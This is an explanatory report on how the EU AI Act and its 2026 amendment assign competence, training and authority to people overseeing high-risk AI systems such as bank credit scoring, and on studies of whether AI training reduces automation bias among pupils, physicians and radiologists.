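# How decentralised AI competence requirements affect human oversight in the European Union

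## What does EU law ask of the people who oversee AI systems?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. When an organisation uses an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the system must be overseen by a person who can understand what it is doing, question it, and override or stop it when needed. The Act sets no common level of competence for overseers. Organisations choose their own, and the authorities of the 27 member states do most of the checking. The law requires overseers to know a lot, and whether oversight can work under this arrangement depends first on how much they must know.

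### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the bans from 2 December 2026 to AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet conditions on design, documentation and oversight. For some other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties. Providers of image generators, for instance, must mark their output as artificial. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most other AI software, such as spam filters. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots.

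An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, where those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Medical devices are the obvious example. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The credit scoring entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald.

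A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has bought a high-risk system. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator points out in AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*. Estimating someone's finances from data about them is profiling on almost any reading. Having a loan officer sign off every decision would not change the classification either, because the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as having no effect on it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, from the law firm Arthur Cox, concludes from the same draft that human oversight cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, since the rules require such oversight for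 high-risk systems.

### Provider and deployer

The Act divides the work of oversight between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company that sells the scoring system is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer the bank assigns to watch the system is the overseer.

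If the bank puts its own brand on the system or modifies it substantially, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The software company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate with the bank. Since the 2026 amendment, this expressly includes telling the bank about known limitations and failure modes. This information matters for oversight because a loan officer cannot work it out from the screen. The company need not cooperate if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

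### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. These measures should match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting. A recital to the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer.

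Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each requires a different kind of knowledge.

Under point (a), the overseer should understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The loan officer needs to know what data the provider used to build the model, how often it errs, and for which applicants it errs most. Monitoring also requires knowing what results are normal. If a broken data feed doubles refusals among self-employed applicants in a month, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and only someone who knows the previous month's figure will notice the change.

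Under point (b), the overseer should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly where the system recommends and a person decides, as in the loan officer's case. She also needs to recognise the conditions that encourage it, such as a long queue and a system that is usually right. Point (b) covers only awareness, and whether awareness changes what people do is a question for experiments.

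Point (c) covers interpreting the system's output. A loan officer cannot interpret a score of 640 until she knows whether it represents a probability of default, and over what period, or only a rank among applicants. The provision also mentions interpretation tools, which in credit scoring often list the factors that lowered a score. Reading such a list takes some statistical understanding. An applicant's postcode may appear on it without causing anything, so a loan officer who tells him that moving house would get him the loan has misread the output.

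Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Knowledge of lending helps more here than knowledge of the model. To overrule a refusal, she needs some independent idea of what a sound borrower looks like, because she cannot check the score against itself. Besides this knowledge, she needs permission to overrule the system.

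Point (e) is the ability to intervene or to halt the system safely, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This requires procedural knowledge of where the control is, when to use it and what happens afterwards. Halting a bank's scoring system is mostly an inconvenience, provided that the bank still has people who can assess applications by hand. But when a medical device is supporting a patient, halting it may be more dangerous than letting it run, so the overseer has to know beforehand which state is safe.

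A provider can put much of what points (a), (c) and (e) require into documentation, training material and the interface. It cannot give the loan officer lending experience or control whether her manager backs her when she overrides the system. Article 14 ensures that a suitable person could oversee the system, but the deployer has to find that person or equip someone for the role.

### Two pairs of eyes for biometric identification

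For remote biometric identification, the legislators went further and set a minimum number of people. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, wording that appears nowhere else in Article 14.

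The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum wherever EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match can do most harm to a person's liberty in these fields, yet a member state can remove this safeguard through its own legislation. The same system could therefore need two human checks in one country but not in another. Even without the second check, the rest of Article 14 still applies.

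### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

The sentence lists four requirements: competence, training, authority and support. Listing competence and training separately suggests that a course certificate does not prove competence and that natural talent does not excuse a lack of training. Authority concerns whether the person is permitted to override the system under Article 14(4)(d), so a loan officer who may only recommend an override to somebody else does not have it. Support presumably means time, tools and colleagues to ask, but the Act defines none of the four terms. Before the 2026 amendment, Article 3 defined 68 terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not competence. The amendment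 added two more definitions, both about the size of companies.

The word "necessary" is most sensibly read as necessary for doing the five things in Article 14(4) with the particular system, and for carrying out the oversight measures that its provider has indicated. On this reading, the competence required depends on the system. There is a good case for this, since people overseeing a credit-scoring model and people overseeing a diagnostic scanner have little to learn in common, and a standard that covered both would have to be very vague or very low. The drawback is that two banks with the same software can assign people of quite different ability, and each can believe that it complies. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight, so the law does not prescribe a course, an examination or a minimum number of hours. Guidelines may eventually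 narrow these differences, as the amended Article 96 includes Article 26 among the provisions on which the Commission is to issue them.

Several other duties in Article 26 depend on the overseer in practice. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems in use. A bank will have no reason to suspect a risk if nobody there can recognise a fault. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but this concession does not extend to Article 26(2), so they must still find a competent overseer.

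### How this differs from AI literacy

This duty to give overseers training, authority and support concerns high-risk systems. It is separate from the AI literacy duty, which is broader and shallower, though people often confuse the two. Article 3(56) defines literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The literacy duty in Article 4, which the 2026 amendment softened, covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on an organisation's behalf. The law firm Linklaters observes in *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* that it applies to AI systems of every kind.

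In the bank, a marketing assistant who drafts emails with a chatbot comes under Article 4. A general course might be enough for her. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* guidance starts with the basics of data and AI and builds up to role-specific training. It says that no particular form of training is compulsory and that organisations don't need a certificate or a standard course to comply with Article 4. The loan officer also comes under Article 4, but a general course would not teach her how the bank's scoring model treats self-employed applicants.

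Recital 91, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, calls for overseers with the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". The words "in particular" suggest that literacy is only one part of the competence an overseer needs. Article 4 now also states that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, but this applies only to the obligation in Article 4, so a bank could not cite it to defend an overseer who does not understand the system.

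### What a regulation leaves to member states

EU legislators have two main instruments, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it into law. A directive binds member states to a result and leaves them to write it into national law, a step called transposition. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation binds banks in Lisbon and Riga to the same provisions, while Directive 2016/680, which covers data protection in police work, applies to officers through national laws that can differ in wording and detail.

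The AI Act is a regulation, so Article 26(2) applies in every member state and national parliaments cannot weaken it. Enforcement, however, is mostly national. Member states appoint the market surveillance authorities and, under Article 99(1), set the penalties within the Act's limits. These may be fines, warnings or non-monetary measures. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises some systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in very large online platforms. Even for these systems, the European Parliament and Council specified in the amendment that the Office's remit includes deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. National authorities supervise all other deployers. The national financial regulator will normally supervise a bank that buys its credit-scoring system from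 another company.

Member states also have some discretion over the substance of the rules. Besides the exemption from the two-person check, they may pass stricter laws on biometric identification after the event. They may also keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers under Article 2(11), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When the duties apply

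Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy (in its amended wording since 27 July 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
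| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, therefore, the bank has the general duty to support literacy but not yet the specific duty to appoint a competent overseer.

For some systems, the second duty may apply later than the date in the table, or never. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to operators, including deployers, of a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off depends on when the type and model first went on the market, so if the software company sold its first copy in 2026, a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 is still not bound by Article 26(2). Only systems intended for public authorities have a final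 deadline to comply.

Product law creates further gaps. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product rules protect people well enough to limit particular requirements of the Act. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Machinery is no longer under the Act's main regime, and the Commission is to write the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so a factory could have a machine designed for oversight without any duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it.

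## Who is responsible for making overseers competent?

Article 26(2) of the AI Act makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system responsible for the competence of the people who oversee it. This provision does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, a bank's only training duty under the Act is the general one on AI literacy in Article 4. The 2026 amendment weakened the Article 4 duty but left it with organisations. The Commission had proposed handing it to the member states, but the European Parliament resisted.

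### How Article 4 changed

Article 4 of the 2024 Act made providers and deployers responsible for seeing, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else operating AI for them had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They had to choose measures that took into account what these people already knew, where they would use the system and on whom. The Act did not define "sufficient", so a bank, for example, had to decide for itself how much a loan officer should know, although an authority or a court could later have found that level too low.

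In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed removing organisations' duty under Article 4 to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission and the member states would instead have had to "encourage" organisations to ensure it, and a bank that ignored the encouragement would not have breached Article 4. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission called the existing duty an "unspecified obligation" and noted that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations.

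The Council, which represents the governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The law firm A&O Shearman found "a genuine split" between the two positions. The Council kept the Commission's model of encouragement and wanted the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that coordinates application of the Act, to recommend common objectives. Parliament wanted to put the duty back on organisations.

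Even so, Parliament did not defend the 2024 wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table of the negotiating positions from May 2026, includes Parliament's version of the recital explaining the change. There, Parliament agreed that "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" did not suit every organisation. It wanted a binding duty to take some action on literacy, without a required level.

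The final text is close to this. Under Article 4(1), as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), organisations must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

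| Version | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage organisations to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council position, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage organisations, with common objectives from the AI Board |
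| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support literacy, with guidance from the Commission |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with help from the Commission and member states |

Removing the word "sufficient" weakens the duty more than adding the sentence about not guaranteeing any individual's level. The phrase "to their best extent" already meant that a bank had not broken the law merely because one employee learned nothing from a good course. But an authority could have asked whether the bank was aiming for a high enough level for the job. Now it can ask only whether the bank has taken measures and whether they take account of the staff, the setting and the people affected, a list the legislators kept. A bank that does nothing fails this test, and one that shows its loan officers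 the same short video as its marketing assistants might fail it too.

### Who decides what

Each organisation decides what its training covers, because Article 4 sets no syllabus, minimum number of hours or test. National authorities may publish guidance under Article 70(8), and they need to take the views of the AI Board and the Commission into account only "as appropriate". A bank that has followed its own regulator's guidance will have a good defence if the regulator later investigates. National guidance could therefore become the working standard in one country but have little influence in another.

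Support comes from the Commission and the member states. The legislators suggest training opportunities, information and exchanges of good practice in recital 8 of the amendment. The only specific product Article 4(2) requires is a set of practical examples, which the Commission must publish on its online information platform. The Article sets no deadline for them and provides no money. The bank must take measures even if its government offers no support.

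Governments disagreed widely about what support should cost them. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains their comments on a draft from February 2026. Sweden wanted governments to work within "existing structures and resources" and asked for explicit budget neutrality. Poland wanted the Commission to provide training materials and funding, particularly for small firms and public administration. The final text requires neither approach, so a well-funded national programme and a web page of links could both count as support.

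Article 4 does not name a supervisor, so the Act's general arrangement applies and national market surveillance authorities check most deployers. In February 2026, Portugal complained that the draft was unclear on supervision and enforcement. It suggested requiring member states to make promoting AI literacy part of their supervisory authorities' work. The legislators did not add such a requirement, so each authority decides how much attention to give literacy alongside banned practices and faulty products.

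Penalties for breaching Article 4 are also national, because the Act sets no specific fine. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the duties it lists. The list omits the literacy duty in Article 4 but includes the deployer's duties in Article 26, so an EU maximum will apply to a bank that assigns an incompetent overseer. Legislators amended the list in 2026 to add duties of cooperation between companies, but did not add Article 4.

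Article 4 is still enforceable. During the negotiations, France warned that organisations might read the gaps in Article 99 as ruling out fines for the duties it did not mention. The amended Article 99(1) largely settles the point by requiring member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, which may include administrative fines. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but within those limits one country can fine a bank that trains nobody while another starts with a warning.

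The systems that the AI Office supervises, such as an assistant that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, are an odd exception. Under the new Article 75c(4), the Office can fine breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list, up to the Article 99(4) maximum. Read literally, this covers Article 4. A company that develops such an assistant and neglects its staff's AI literacy could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover, while the penalty for a bank that buys the assistant and neglects its own staff's literacy depends on national law.

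### What the AI Board can add

The AI Board's recommendations are the closest Article 4 comes to a common standard. Article 4(3) requires the Board to adopt recommendations to help the Commission and member states promote AI literacy, "including by setting out common objectives". The Article sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the Board had adopted any recommendations by early December 2026.

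The recommendations are addressed to governments and the Commission. They would affect a bank only if its national authority built them into guidance or training. The February draft called the objectives "non-binding". The legislators later dropped the word, but this changes little because a recommendation does not bind anyone. Slovakia had asked for objectives that were non-binding but also clear, measurable and verifiable. Such objectives would at least let outsiders compare countries, but the final text does not require them to be measurable.

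They are also likely to be too general for overseers. The Board must take European competence frameworks into account, and recital 8 gives as examples DigComp, which describes citizens' digital skills, and a framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither was written for somebody who has to decide whether a credit score is wrong. Article 4(3) concerns only literacy, so the Board could satisfy it without addressing the system-specific competence that Article 26(2) requires.

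### What the EU Treaties allow

The EU may not have set a required level of competence because it had no power to do so. Articles 165 and 166 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allow the EU to support national policies on education and vocational training. They rule out harmonising national laws in these fields and leave member states responsible for the content of teaching and for the content and organisation of vocational training. Under these articles, the EU could not order vocational schools to teach AI oversight or make every member state create a diploma for overseers.

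But Article 4 places a duty on organisations that develop or use AI, and it rests on a different power, Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to make the internal market work. Article 114 is the legal basis of the amendment and the main legal basis of the 2024 Act. The question is whether the EU can use it to regulate training at work when Article 166 stops the EU from harmonising training law.

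The Court of Justice faced a similar overlap in a 2000 case about a directive on tobacco advertising. The Treaty excluded harmonisation of national health laws in much the same way. The Court held that internal market legislation could still affect health, provided that the EU was not using it to get round the exclusion. It annulled the directive because the advertising ban went well beyond what the internal market could justify. By analogy, the EU can probably set competence requirements for people who operate a product sold across Europe, because different national requirements would hamper trade in it. Its legal case would be weaker if the real aim were to reform vocational training.

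Directive 2014/17/EU on mortgage credit, which also rests on Article 114, is a precedent close to the loan officer's work. It requires lenders' staff to have an appropriate level of knowledge and competence. An annex lists the subjects they must know, including how to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, and member states set minimum requirements on that basis. The EU has thus already specified what some bank employees must know without taking control of member states' vocational schools.

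Article 114 does not cover provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons, which could be a problem for a training duty designed mainly to benefit workers. A competence rule for overseers is easier to defend because it mainly protects the people the system affects. Any such rule would also have to be proportionate, which would be hard to show for a single examination covering overseers of both credit models and medical scanners.

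The Treaties help explain why Article 4 relies on support and recommendations for national education systems, but not why it sets no level for employers. The legislators gave reasons of cost and suitability in recital 8.

### The dispute over a binding duty

The Commission argued in its 2025 proposal that organisations differ too much for one duty to suit them all. It said a "one-size-fits-all solution" made the duty ineffective and placed an extra burden on smaller firms. It also thought that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it. The legislators repeated most of this in recital 8 but dropped the claim that the duty was ineffective. By then the duty had applied for less than a year and a half, which is a short time for judging a training requirement.

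There is little evidence on cost. The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but its memorandum gives no separate figure for literacy. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Its written consultation of small and medium-sized firms drew 106 responses. A small firm does find it harder than a large bank to work out what an undefined legal duty requires, but that is a reason to tell the firm what to do, and perhaps to pay for it.

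Germany's complaint was more justified. It told the other governments that Article 4 had caused businesses "too many uncertainties", and it wanted a recital on the importance of literacy, practical guidelines and free online courses. Uncertainty matters because a firm that does not know how much training is sufficient may buy far too much or none. The final text reduces the legal risk by requiring less, but it gives firms little guidance on what good training looks like. The Commission's practical examples will have to provide that guidance.

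The criticism that the old duty was one-size-fits-all is less convincing, because the 2024 text already required organisations to adapt their measures to their staff and the context. Estonia argued in the Council that governments could support small firms in different ways without taking responsibility away from providers and deployers. Slovenia agreed that public support was useful but argued that it should not replace "clear and binding obligations". Both proposed wording that would have kept employers responsible for a sufficient level of AI literacy.

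Much depends on whether organisations would train their staff properly without a legal duty. They have good commercial reasons to teach staff to use AI quickly, but weaker reasons to teach them to doubt it. When a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the borrower bears most of the harm. The bank loses some interest income but may never find out, because it cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Organisations that treat AI literacy as a "strategic priority" could therefore fail to teach staff to doubt AI, the skill that matters most for oversight.

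In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) recommended that providers and deployers should still have to ensure AI literacy among their staff. They accepted new duties for governments in addition to this one, according to the *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal* from AZOP, the Croatian data protection authority. The final text also gives duties to both governments and organisations, but the duty on organisations is weaker than the two bodies recommended.

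Samuel Goodger made a broader case for binding rules in the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026), an opinion piece against the Commission's original proposal. He cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a government model wrongly flagged more than 30,000 cases, and a later welfare system that Amsterdam withdrew after a pilot. The examples show how much harm a poorly supervised system can do, but they are weaker evidence for general literacy training. Audits uncovered the problems during the Amsterdam pilot, and auditing a model takes far more expertise than Article 4 required of ordinary staff.

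After the deal, the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations objected to the final wording. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they argued that the change may make the duty less direct and harder to enforce, and could leave staff less able to challenge AI outputs in areas such as welfare and predictive policing. They compared this to letting safety-critical professionals operate complex systems without proper training.

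The Commission answered this comparison in its proposal by saying that people who oversee high-risk systems have their own, stricter training rule. Article 26(2) does set such a rule, but the amendment that softened Article 4 also postponed it. From late July 2026 until 2 December 2027, a welfare office can use a high-risk system with only the softened Article 4 governing its staff's training. After that, whether the stricter rule makes up for the softer one depends on how organisations and authorities apply it.

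Critics can also overstate what the amendment removed. The 2024 text was binding but hardly set a minimum, since each organisation decided what level was sufficient and the EU never specified the lowest acceptable one. The amendment removed the word "sufficient", which regulators and courts could have defined over time. Their rulings might have created a real minimum across the EU, or a different one in each of the 27 member states.

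Portugal warned in February 2026 that leaving implementation entirely to member states could lead to "divergent literacy standards", and it asked the Commission to define common principles and minimum elements together with the AI Board. Poland also wanted coordinated EU support so that people in all member states could develop their skills on equal terms. The legislators provided common objectives and practical examples, but a bank that disagrees with them can still comply with Article 4.

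## Does training make human oversight work better?

The AI Act's training duties assume that people who know more about AI will catch more of its mistakes, which is partly true. Subject-matter expertise helps, and practice with a system's errors probably does too. But people often follow a system they know can be wrong, even when they know how it is wrong. Some of the reasons involve time, authority and pay, which training cannot change.

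### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to define when oversight is effective. They started from its purpose, which they took to be reducing risk, and argued that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** some action open to her would really avert the harm.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose that action.
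- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which is hard for someone exhausted or bored.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

An overseer who lacks any one of these will fail. Suppose a loan officer spots a wrongly refused applicant, but her override goes into a queue that nobody reads. She has knowledge and good intentions, but her override is only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". If her overrides take effect but her bonus depends on the number of files she closes, she may stop looking for wrong refusals.

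Sterz and colleagues left competence out of the four conditions because they see it as a means of meeting them, since a competent overseer is more likely to know what is going on, keep her attention on it and use her powers well. Article 26(2) requires competence, training, authority and support, which overlap with much of what the four conditions require. It sets no requirement for overseers' intentions, so a bank could comply with its wording and still reward its overseers for agreeing with the system.

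Training could in principle help with all four conditions, according to Sterz and colleagues. But their list of factors that help or hinder oversight suggests that most of the conditions also depend on things other than training.

| Condition | What training can change | What depends on the employer or provider |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether she knows the controls and can use them quickly | Whether the controls exist, and whether her overrides take effect |
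| Epistemic access | Her knowledge of the system's limits and her skill at recognising its errors | What the interface shows her, and how long she has for each case |
| Self-control | Whether she notices her attention slipping | Workload, monotony and exhaustion |
| Fitting intentions | Whether she understands what the role demands | Targets, pay and conflicting duties |

Training has most to offer on knowledge, so the experiments should show their clearest benefits there.

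### Do general AI courses help?

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging and revising prompts, the instructions that a user types into a chatbot. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

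The workshop changed how pupils used the chatbot. Those who attended accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

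This is decent evidence that a short course can make people more questioning for a couple of days. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru of a task closer to an overseer's, in which a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

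A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 examined the same problem among professionals. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

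The physicians given the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians given the errors also had the correct leading diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% against 90.5%.

After twenty hours of training, these physicians were still susceptible to bad advice. The trial did not test whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

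*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, has the same limitation because all of them had received AI training. Such results can support the use of AI by trained doctors, but they cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the AI.

However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI literacy training. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. The physicians with access evidently left good advice unused,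 and a course could plausibly teach people to use more of it.

Using good advice and rejecting bad advice are different skills, and a course can improve one while damaging the other. A course that leads doctors to rely on a model more will raise their scores as long as the model is usually right, but an overseer's value depends on the cases where the model is wrong. Trials that report only average accuracy with a well-functioning model are therefore weak evidence about oversight.

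The models in these trials are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. The figures for how much AI helps are therefore out of date, but the Pakistani result is less affected because the researchers planted the errors themselves. If anything, better models make the overseer's job harder. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

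### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, raised the possibility that AI literacy makes people worse at judging their own performance. They asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT-4o. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people, which paid participants for accurate self-assessment, replicated the pattern.

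Nobody in these studies took a course, so the results don't show that courses make people overconfident. The researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire on which people rated their own abilities. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores, and this alone could produce the correlation.

People do not always overestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment with 704 participants in which all five groups underestimated their results on a final test, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of six. Some participants received feedback meant to make them monitor their own thinking. This reduced their reliance on the AI assistant but did not make their estimates significantly more accurate. It seems easier to change how people work with AI than to improve how accurately they judge their own performance.

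Fernandes and colleagues' result suggests that an employee's confidence about AI is weak evidence that they would be good at overseeing it. This matters when a bank chooses an overseer, because the most confident employee is an obvious candidate.

### Expertise in the subject and practice on the system

Knowledge of lending or medicine offers some protection. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

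| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so an employer who looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay for a very experienced radiologist. The very experienced radiologists did better than the others when the suggestions were wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

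According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than specialists do, and people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. Giving a loan officer a quick, independent way to check a score, such as direct access to the applicant's bank statements, might therefore help as much as a training course would.

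Automation bias can also account for a large share of the errors people make when working with AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians each looked for torn ligaments on knee scans both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, though they may still have made fewer errors overall with it than without it.

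Results can look much better when people work with a real, accurate model. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists adopted the model's error and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 readings. The mammogram experiment involved a different task and used simulated advice with a far higher error rate, so it is hard to say why the pathologists did better.

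*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in ordinary clinical work. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assistance with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which the researchers took as evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. This is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

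None of these studies involved training, and experience takes years to acquire. Practising on the specific system is quicker. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training could become better at spotting such errors later, on the real system. They also acknowledge that the benefits of training overseers have been inconsistent across studies.

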